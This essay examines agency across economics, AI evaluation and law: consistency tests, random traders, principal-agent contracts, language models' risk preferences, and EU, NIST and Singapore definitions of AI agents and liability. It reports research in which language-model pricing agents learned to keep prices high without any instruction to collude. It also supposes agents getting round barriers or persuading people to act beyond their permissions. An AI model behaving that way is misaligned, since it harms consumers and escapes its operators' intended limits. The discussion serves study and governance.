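A test is informative only if something could fail it. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing people with imaginary shoppers who pick a point on their budget line at random. On each day, a third of the baskets that cost 7 would also have been affordable on the other day. A random shopper produces the forbidden cycle only if both her choices fall in those thirds, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so she passes the test eight times in nine.

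More budgets make the test harder to pass. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) applied Bronars' method to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and in the other, they chose between gambles.

| Experiment | Random choosers who fail | People who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 75% | 9% |
| Gambles over gains | 91% | 44% |

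Many of the violations by people choosing gambles were small, so these people were more consistent than they look. Only 14 percent of them scored below 0.95 on the efficiency index, compared with 80 percent of the random choosers.

Adding more goods has the opposite effect. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, simulated random purchases at prices that varied about as much as those in real supermarkets. With ten purchases from a range of 24 goods, 99.96 percent of the random shoppers passed. A cycle requires at least one basket heavily weighted towards goods that are cheap on another day, and random spending across many goods rarely produces such a basket. We therefore learn almost nothing about a household when its weekly shopping passes the test.

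Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) respond in *Are consumers rational?* with a test that reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the consumer behaves randomly until the data show otherwise. This seems the better starting point for using the test as evidence of agency.

Even a demanding test can't exclude devices. A program that always spends half its budget on bread and half on milk will never violate GARP, even though it doesn't compare baskets, because its purchases maximise the amount of bread multiplied by the amount of milk. Failure is also ambiguous, since the shopper may have had guests on the second day who drank a lot of milk. Andreoni and colleagues report that even very drunk people choose fairly consistently, which suggests that consistency requires less than what we usually call good judgement.

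### Markets of random traders

Economists can sometimes get the right answer without assuming that people are agents. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that demand would fall when prices rose even if every consumer chose at random. Someone with 12 to spend who picks a random point on her budget line spends 6 on apples on average, which buys six apples at a price of 1 and three at a price of 2. Peck (2006) shows that this average demand is exactly what a single utility maximiser would buy, although individual random shoppers often make inconsistent choices.

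According to Langlois's *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (2009), the economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, because he took for granted that consumers accept the market's prices. Somebody has to set and change those prices, and random shopping doesn't explain who does it or why.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, had random programs set the prices as well. In their auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. One group of programs named any price at random. The other group did the same but never bought a good for more than it was worth to them or sold one for less than it had cost them. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the efficiency figures for the five markets, where efficiency is the percentage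 of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Market | Random, without limits | Random, no trades at a loss | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The limit works so well because efficiency depends on who trades, not on the price. If a buyer values a good at 10 and it cost the seller 6, a trade creates a gain of 4 at any price, and the price only divides that gain between them. Value is lost when the wrong people trade, as when a buyer who values the good at 5 buys it from a seller whose cost was 6. That trade can't happen if neither side accepts a loss.

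Gode and Sunder called the limit a budget constraint and concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the market, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market imposes this limit. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but he doesn't know what the good is worth to her and has no reason to care if she overpays. The limit therefore comes from the traders, who refuse deals that would make them worse off.

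This objection is convincing because the programs without limits faced the same market rules and did much worse. The experiment therefore shows that efficiency requires very little agency, but not that it requires none.

Steady prices require more than limited random trading. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how widely prices varied within a trading period. The typical standard deviation was 8.53 with the limited random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that used past bids and trades to estimate which offers would succeed. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, likewise distinguishes market outcomes that are robust to traders' intelligence from those sensitive to it.

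### When people respond to the policy

Becker's random shoppers behave differently from real people when a change is expected. If a government announces that petrol prices will double next month, real drivers fill their tanks this month, but random shoppers buy the same amount as usual until the price rises, because only their current budget constrains them.

The economist Robert Lucas generalised this point in 1976. He argued that a relationship in past data may break down when a government tries to exploit it, because the relationship depends on what people expected under the old policy. Imagine a country where unemployment follows the rule

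unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with all figures in percent. People have long expected inflation of 2 percent, and in years when it was unexpectedly 4 percent, unemployment fell to 4. A government that knows only these records might raise inflation permanently to 6 percent, expecting unemployment of 3 percent. But once workers and firms expect 6 percent, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5.

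The Lucas critique is the economic version of the distinction between a one-day trial and a lasting change to which agents adapt. Past data are still useful, because an economist who had modelled expectations separately would have predicted the outcome correctly. Even the simple forecast would have worked if people had followed a fixed rule, as thermostats do.

Contracts also depend on how people respond to incentives. Principal-agent theory uses the word "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The usual problem is that the principal can't observe everything the agent does.

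For example, a shop owner earns 20 from each sale, and a salesperson makes a sale to a given customer with probability 0.8 if she works hard and 0.4 if she doesn't. Working hard is as unpleasant for her as losing 2. On a fixed wage she has no financial reason to make the effort. With a bonus of b per sale, she works hard if

0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.4b,

which means a bonus of at least 5. Apart from the fixed wage, the owner then expects 0.8 × (20 − 5) = 12 per customer, compared with 0.4 × 20 = 8 without a bonus. Offering the same bonus to a vending machine would achieve nothing.

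The salesperson responds to the contract as written, not to what the owner hoped for. If her bonus depends on sales but not on returns, she has a reason to sell people things they will bring back. The owner therefore has to predict both what she wants and which actions the contract makes worthwhile for her.

### The firm as one agent

Economists often treat a firm as a single agent that maximises profit, although it consists of many people. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, and their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose, for example, that three directors are deciding whether to build a factory. They all agree that they should build it if demand will grow and the firm can afford it, and otherwise not.

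| Director | Will demand grow? | Can we afford it? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for building and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it meets three conditions: it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

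A firm that has to act must give up one of these conditions. Its directors could vote only on demand and affordability and use the results to decide the rest. The firm would then build the factory, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that we can't simply equate such a group's judgements with its members' judgements on the same questions, so it makes sense to treat the group as an agent.

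The directors' votes and the procedure together determine the result, which a spreadsheet could calculate, so no group mind is required. But someone who predicted the firm's decision by asking the directors about the factory would get it wrong, while someone who knew the firm's official view of demand and its finances would get it right. By Dennett's standard, that is a good reason to attribute the judgement to the firm.

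Consistency isn't enough for agency. A better reason to treat the firm as an agent is that it would reconsider its decision about the factory if taxes or wages changed. When the managers' interests differ from the owners', economists also have to look inside the firm, and they then treat the owners as the principal and the managers as agents, rather than the whole firm as a single agent.

### Language models as choosers

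Researchers now give economists' consistency tests to language models. In one standard task described in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and a coin toss decides which account's money it receives. It does this 25 times at different rates. A program that ignores the rates and always puts 50 points in each account would get a perfect score for consistency, so experimenters should also check whether the model's choices change with the rates.

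Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments. One example offers an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. A common formula values an investment with return m and standard deviation s at

m − (r/2) s²,

where r measures dislike of risk. The two options are equally good when 0.05 − 0.005r = 0.12 − 0.02r, so r ≈ 4.7. Anyone who follows this formula and takes the safer option must have an r above that.

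Buchanan and Foster had each model answer with a single token. A language model gives every possible token an internal score u, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how randomly it picks one. The odds between answers A and B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ).

This matches a standard economic model of choice in which u is utility and the rest is noise. Economists have to infer a person's u from many choices, but they can read u directly from an AI model whose internal workings are public.

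The same formula describes how a model completes "The capital of France is", so the formula alone doesn't show that the scores are preferences. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave like preferences. The models ranked investments consistently, or nearly so, and rejected options that were worse in every respect. All of them made risk-averse choices, and the degree of risk aversion varied with the company that made the model.

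The strength of the preferences was less stable. Moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. These effects change which option the model chooses mainly when two options are almost equally attractive. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a specific attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched that target.

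Single-token answers resemble snap judgements more than deliberation, so these results may not apply to models that reason before they choose. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It is safer to attribute a preference to a particular model in a particular setting than to language models in general.

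### Programs that keep prices high

A pricing program can affect a market whether or not it has anything like preferences. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how profitable each action has been, learned to charge more than the competitive price in simulated markets. Sara Fish and her colleagues then found that language models did the same without any instruction to collude.

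Real markets provide evidence too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests the increase came from how the programs interacted, not just from better forecasts of demand.

High prices can persist for at least two reasons. Suppose two stations each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. A station might keep its price high because it expects its rival to retaliate. If each week's profit counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous week's, staying high is worth

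10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,

while cutting the price and then facing low prices for ever is worth

15 + 0.9 × 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 69.

Alternatively, each program may have tried the low price only while its rival was also charging it. Its table then records 6 for the low price and 10 for the high one, so it keeps charging the high price and never tries the low price against a high-priced rival, which would earn 15. No threat of punishment is keeping the price high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies Q-learning firms whose prices stay high without any communication, and points out that tests for punishment can miss some of these high prices.

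A record of prices looks the same in both cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by lowering one station's price for a while and seeing whether the other retaliates. She could also give a program the profits it would have made at other prices. The program with the incomplete table would start to undercut its rival, while one whose estimates already accounted for retaliation would have no reason to change. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites related research that found that whether prices end up competitive depends on the program's design, particularly on whether it learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

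Drivers pay the same for fuel either way. The difference matters to a regulator because giving the programs more information would do little in the first case but might lower prices in the second.

### Whose choice is it?

People may increasingly leave buying and investing to software. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) considers how personal AI assistants could take part in markets on people's behalf. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses what would happen to markets and firms if AI systems carried out long, complex tasks with little supervision.

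Hadfield and Koh accept that such systems optimise something, but write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", because machine learning tends to make their goals opaque. This makes principal-agent theory harder to apply to them. The shop owner can design a bonus because he can safely assume that his salesperson likes money. A bonus paid to a language model might have no effect, or an unexpected one. Its developers can reward it during training instead, but they may not know what goals it has learned.

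If an owner tells a program to buy ten shares whenever the price falls below 50, the owner is clearly the one choosing. It is less clear who is choosing if she tells a language model to "invest sensibly". Buchanan and Foster point out that nobody can specify in advance what she would want in every situation, so the model's own attitude to risk determines what it does where her instructions are incomplete.

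An experimenter can measure how much of the choice comes from the client and how much from the model by varying each separately. Here are some made-up results for the share of savings put into stocks.

| Client | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 50% |
| Bold | 40% | 60% |

Changing the client moves the share by 10 percentage points, while changing the model moves it by 20. An economist trying to predict these clients' investments would therefore learn more from testing the models than from interviewing the clients.

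The client is still the economic agent in one sense, because the gains and losses are hers. She can also respond to incentives at a higher level by switching to another model. But if most investors used the same model, how much risk it takes would start to affect share prices, and a survey of the investors might not explain the change.

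## Agency in law and technology governance

Suppose a client tells a language model to "invest sensibly" and it loses most of her savings. An economist can estimate how much of the choice was hers and how much was the model's, but a court has to decide who pays. Regulators face the earlier question of which kinds of system need special rules at all. Both questions seem to depend on whether the model is an agent, though lawmakers mostly try to avoid having to determine that.

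### Definitions in current rules

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. The European Union's AI Act, a typical example, regulates "AI systems", which it describes as machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", may show "adaptiveness" after deployment, and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence their surroundings.

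A thermostat has some autonomy in this sense, because it works without anyone pressing a switch. It doesn't adapt, but the Act doesn't require adaptation. The word "infer" excludes it, since one of the Act's explanatory recitals says the definition shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A thermostat that has learned from data when a family usually comes home would probably be an AI system, while one with a dial would not, even if both keep the house at 20 degrees.

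In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that the Act has no separate category for agents because its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. The Commission adds that people broadly agree an agent must at least be able to "receive and process input" from its environment and act on the result. A thermostat meets this minimum, but the minimum has no legal effect, since the Commission is only describing how people use the word, and it calls its own views preliminary.

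An agent's duties under the Act depend mostly on what it is for and whom it deals with. Transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* reports that the Commission's guidance on those rules includes wording specifically about agents. Stricter rules for high-risk uses follow in December 2027 and August 2028. Agency matters directly only when the Commission decides whether a model poses a systemic risk, since the model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards that finding.

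The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI risk framework in 2023. It describes an AI system as one that can, for given objectives, generate outputs such as decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A thermostat arguably qualifies, because it has an objective and its outputs change the temperature of the room.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is much narrower. It describes an agent system as "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. NIST asked only about systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded ordinary chatbots.

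A definition by parts fails the requirement that a general definition of agency should treat living and built things alike, since bacteria don't contain scaffolding software. But it suits NIST's purpose well, because an inspector can check a product for those parts. Such an inspection may not show whether the word "discretionary" applies, because a model that picks its own next step may contain the same parts as one that always follows the same three steps. NIST doesn't specify a test to distinguish them.

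People agree about the risks of AI agents without agreeing on a definition. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing security principles still apply but need adapting. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that "AI agent" has no rigorous, settled definition and that this is in some ways a healthy sign, because developers are still experimenting.

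Technical standards may eventually determine what counts as an agent in practice. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), NIST promises to support industry-led standards, shared protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. If banks and websites one day require agents to identify themselves, they will treat any system with the right credentials as an agent.

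The most detailed guidance is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator. It states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists common features, which are some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. It focuses on agents built on language models but notes that others follow fixed rules. Compliance is voluntary. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an update in May added case studies from organisations that had applied the framework.

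The table applies each wording to three systems. The verdicts are inferences from the texts, not official rulings.

| Wording | Thermostat | Chatbot that only answers questions | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | No: it follows a rule that people wrote | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission, "AI agent" | Yes: it reads the temperature and acts on it | Unclear: it depends on whether a reply is an action | Yes |
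| NIST 2023, "AI system" | Arguably: its decisions serve an objective and warm a room | Yes | Yes |
| NIST 2026, "AI agent system" | No: it contains no generative model | No: it changes nothing outside itself | Yes, if it can make lasting changes |
| IMDA, common features of an agent | No: it doesn't plan | No: it takes no further steps | Yes |

Official definitions, like the formal criteria, differ on whether a thermostat is an agent. The official definitions give the same answer for a language model with tools, which is the case regulators care about and the hardest one to classify under the formal criteria.

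Osmond and Jego think most of these definitions focus on the wrong thing. They argue that autonomy comes from running a model in a loop and is not a level. Foster also uses the loop to distinguish agents from models. On Osmond and Jego's view, an enormous model that only writes text has no agency, while a small, old one in a loop with permission to change a database has a lot. They are right that an inspector can usually learn more from the loop and the permissions than from the model's size. But two copies of the same looped system can differ greatly in independence if one needs approval for every payment and the other for none. Their proposed definition also includes "minimal human intervention", which is itself a matter of degree.

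They also claim that developers can't foresee an agent's intermediate steps, because those steps aren't deterministic. This doesn't follow, since anyone who keeps rolling a die can foresee that a six will come up eventually, even without being able to predict the next roll. A developer who lets a model delete files can likewise foresee that it will sometimes delete the wrong one.

### Scales and profiles

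Several researchers have proposed scales of agency for use in governance, instead of a single definition. In an early attempt in 2023, Alan Chan and his colleagues suggested that a system is more agentic the less its operators need to tell it how to reach a goal, the more directly it affects the world, the more it behaves as if it has a goal, and the further ahead it plans.

In 2025 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed profiling AI systems on four dimensions. **Autonomy** is how far a system can act without outside direction, and **efficacy** is how much it can affect its environment. **Goal complexity** is how elaborate its goals are, and **generality** is the range of tasks it can handle. A Go program would have considerable autonomy during a match, since nobody approves its moves, and fairly high goal complexity, since winning involves many smaller aims. Its generality would be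 very low, and so would its efficacy, because it only affects a board. A driverless taxi also has low generality, but its efficacy is higher because it can kill someone. A regulator can use these profiles to justify crash tests for the taxi without deciding which of the two is more of an agent.

The AI Agent Index is a survey of particular products by academic researchers. Its first edition covered 67 systems, and its 2025 edition covers 30 prominent ones in more depth, using public information and correspondence with developers. It found that most developers disclose little about safety and evaluations. The index is useful as a record of what developers document, but it doesn't show how strongly any of the 30 systems pursues a goal.

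None of these schemes includes a standard procedure that would lead two assessors to the same rating. IMDA comes closest, because it separates an agent's **action-space**, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy in deciding when and how to act. An auditor can list the tools and check whether each one can only read data or can also change it. IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement:

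1. The agent proposes and a person approves every step.
2. They work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps.
3. The agent works alone and needs approval only for critical steps or after failures.
4. The agent needs no approval, though someone may check its work afterwards.

An auditor could easily turn these levels into a number, although IMDA doesn't. Suppose two customer-service systems have the same tools and each issues 1,000 refunds. The first asks for approval 900 times and the second 50 times, so the first acts alone in 10 percent of cases and the second in 95 percent.

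This measures how much freedom people have given a system, which is often what a regulator needs to know. It doesn't measure agency in any sense that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed. A simple script that refunds every order under 20 pounds would act alone in 100 percent of cases. To distinguish the script from a more flexible system, the auditor would have to change what refunds achieve, for example by telling both systems that a fraudster is now collecting them, and see which one changes its behaviour.

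### Rules addressed to someone

Law relies on an older idea of agency, which concerns the people who have to obey the law. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) argues that law works by setting standards, communicating them, and attaching penalties to breaking them. This method only makes sense if people can understand rules, control their conduct to comply, and deliberate about what to do. Lucy gives the example of ordering the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October every year, which would be silly because trees can do none of these things.

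Lucy contrasts law with what the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls technological management, which makes unwanted actions impossible. A speed limit is an instruction that a driver can disobey, while a speed limiter prevents her from speeding whether or not she understands the rule. Lucy concludes that moving from law to technological management will reduce the amount of human agency in the world, and he argues that this amount can be calculated.

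Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of options, is one way to quantify the difference between a fine and a speed limiter. A driver who can choose between driving slowly, at the limit, or too fast has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. A fine makes speeding more expensive but leaves all three options open, whereas a limiter removes speeding and leaves her with 1 bit. The loss is small and arguably worth it on a motorway, but Lucy is concerned about a society in which networked devices impose such limits everywhere.

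People who deploy AI agents can use either approach on them. Telling a model not to pay out more than 500 pounds resembles a law, while giving it an account that contains only 500 pounds resembles a limiter. IMDA recommends bounding agents' tools and access at the planning stage. This is sensible because such limits don't depend on the model understanding or following an instruction. Their effectiveness still depends on the kind of system, because an adaptive one may find a way round a barrier that would stop a script.

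Language models seem to have some of the capacities Lucy lists. They can usually restate a rule in their own words and often change what they do because of it. Lucy allows that some animals may also be able to deliberate. But legal enforcement relies on penalties, and a fine has no effect on a model that owns no property. The obvious solution is to address the law to the people and companies around the model.

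### The person who is supposed to be in control

Rules on human oversight give a person the job of watching the system. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, and under IMDA's framework humans remain responsible even when agents act autonomously. These rules are based on the assumption that the person is the one who can judge a situation and intervene.

Some philosophers of technology dispute this assumption. Suppose a loan officer reads each application with a computer-generated risk score at the top. After a year, she rarely disagrees with the score and has become worse at judging applications without it. She can still reason about them, but habit and tiredness may determine what she does. Because she forms her opinion with the score in front of her, even she may be unable to tell whether a particular refusal came from her or from the program. If so,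 requiring a human in the loop guarantees very little, because the requirement relies on a capacity she may not be using.

These philosophers define agency by relationships instead of inner capacities. In one version, anything that makes a practical difference to what people do is an agent. The scoring program would be an agent in an office that follows its scores but not in one that ignores them, even though the software is the same. The rock in the drainpipe would also be an agent, at least for the farmer whose field it floods.

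This view draws attention to things that rules about human judgement neglect, such as how the screen presents the score. However, it doesn't help decide who should have duties. Both the rock and the farmer affect the field, but only the farmer can receive an order to clear the pipe. Oversight rules also only need to assume that people can use their judgement, and that an employer can organise the work so that they do.

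The AI Act says that overseers should be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent. It recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regularly auditing whether the oversight still works.

The loan officer's employer could run such an audit by adding 40 deliberately bad recommendations to a month's applications. If she rejects 36 of them, her oversight is real, but if she rejects only 4, or 10 percent, her signature is mostly a formality. Someone who approves every application regardless of what the file contains is behaving like a device in that job.

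### Who answers for the harm

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and lawyers. It does not readily extend to AI agents, because it requires the agent to be a person who agrees to act under a client's control and then owes the client duties such as loyalty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

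If a travel agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day, the traveller may be able to claim compensation from him because he owed her a duty of care. If a language model makes the same mistake, she can't claim anything from the model. She might have a claim against the company that sold it, depending on the contract, but otherwise the law probably treats the booking as her own.

A firm can be an agent in the legal sense because the law treats companies as persons. As Lucy notes, the category of legal persons rarely matches that of human beings exactly. Parliaments could therefore make a language model a legal person too, whether or not it passes the tests of agency. However, unless someone also gave the model money or insurance, an injured person could sue it but couldn't collect damages from it.

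*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a way to assign responsibility that doesn't require legal personhood. If a person or organisation has authorised an agent to act on its behalf and can withdraw that authority, this mandate makes them responsible. If there is no such mandate, responsibility rests with the agent's current owner, who must be identifiable and able to shut the agent down. The framework is purely theoretical, and it sets a demanding minimum for agency that includes weighing what matters in a situation. But its rule for responsibility would work just as well for a system that fell short of that minimum, since the system would still have an owner.

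Similarly, under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, including evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm or that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

Suppose a warehouse's ordering system cancels a hospital's delivery and the hospital sues. Without the Californian rule, the warehouse might argue that the system made its own decision, and both sides would call experts to debate whether software can decide anything. Winning that debate wouldn't help the warehouse under the rule, which bars this defence if the system was an agent; if it was only a device, the system made no independent decision to blame. The hospital's case then depends on ordinary questions, such as whether the warehouse tested the system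 properly.

The law doesn't create automatic liability, so the hospital still has to prove its case. It also doesn't settle how a developer, a company that modified the system and a company that used it should share the cost. Osmond and Jego describe a typical difficulty, in which one company releases a model and another runs it in a loop with access to a live database. The second company gave the system most of its power to act, but the first may know much more about the model's faults.

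Tests of agency can still provide useful evidence in such a case. If the developer had swapped the system's tools in a trial and found that the system kept using the old ones, the developer could have foreseen trouble after a software update. The court could use that result without ruling on whether the system was an agent.

### The costs of a wrong definition

Liability rules can avoid defining an agent more easily than rules that apply in advance, such as a duty to register a product. Advance rules have to specify which products they cover, and they can cover too many or too few.

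Suppose registration costs 2,000 pounds per product and always prevents serious harm. A broad definition of an agent, such as anything that processes input and acts on it, covers 50,000 products, including thermostats and spam filters, of which 500 are dangerous. A narrow definition covers 400 of the dangerous products and nothing else.

| Definition | Products covered | Total cost | Dangerous products missed |
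|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 50,000 | £100 million | 0 |
| Narrow | 400 | £0.8 million | 100 |

The broad definition costs an extra 99.2 million pounds and catches 100 more dangerous products, so it is worth having only if those products would otherwise do an average of more than 992,000 pounds of damage each.

This calculation assumes that companies don't respond to the definition. But a legal definition lasts, so companies can adapt to it. If half the 400 companies redescribe or slightly redesign their products to escape the narrow definition, it misses 300 dangerous products instead of 100. The broad definition is then worth having if each of those 300 products would do more than 332,000 pounds of damage.

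If legal duties depended on them, several current definitions would give developers a reason to design systems that fall outside them. Osmond and Jego report that the EU's data protection supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several smaller agents. A developer could avoid that label by giving all the work to one agent with many tools. Osmond and Jego warn more generally that definitions limited to the most advanced systems create a safe harbour for single models that already plan and act by themselves. A developer might avoid NIST's definition by replacing the generative model with another kind of program that does the same job.

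Companies find it harder to avoid duties by relabelling a system when those duties depend on what the system can do. If every system that can move more than 10,000 pounds without approval needs an audit, a company can escape the audit only by lowering the system's limit or adding an approval step. Either change makes the system safer, so the regulator has little reason to object. A crude trading script that can move that much would need an audit even if it failed every test of agency, and a thermostat wouldn't need one even if it were called an agent.

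The AI Act partly follows this approach by basing many duties on a system's intended purpose. Osmond and Jego object that a fixed purpose suits agents badly, because agents find new ways to reach a goal and may do things nobody planned. A company might also sell a general office assistant that its customers then use to reject job applicants. Rules based on permissions would handle some of these cases better, since an inspector can check what the assistant has access to before anyone knows what it will do. But permissions can understate what an assistant can bring about. One that can only send emails can still persuade people to take actions it can't take itself.
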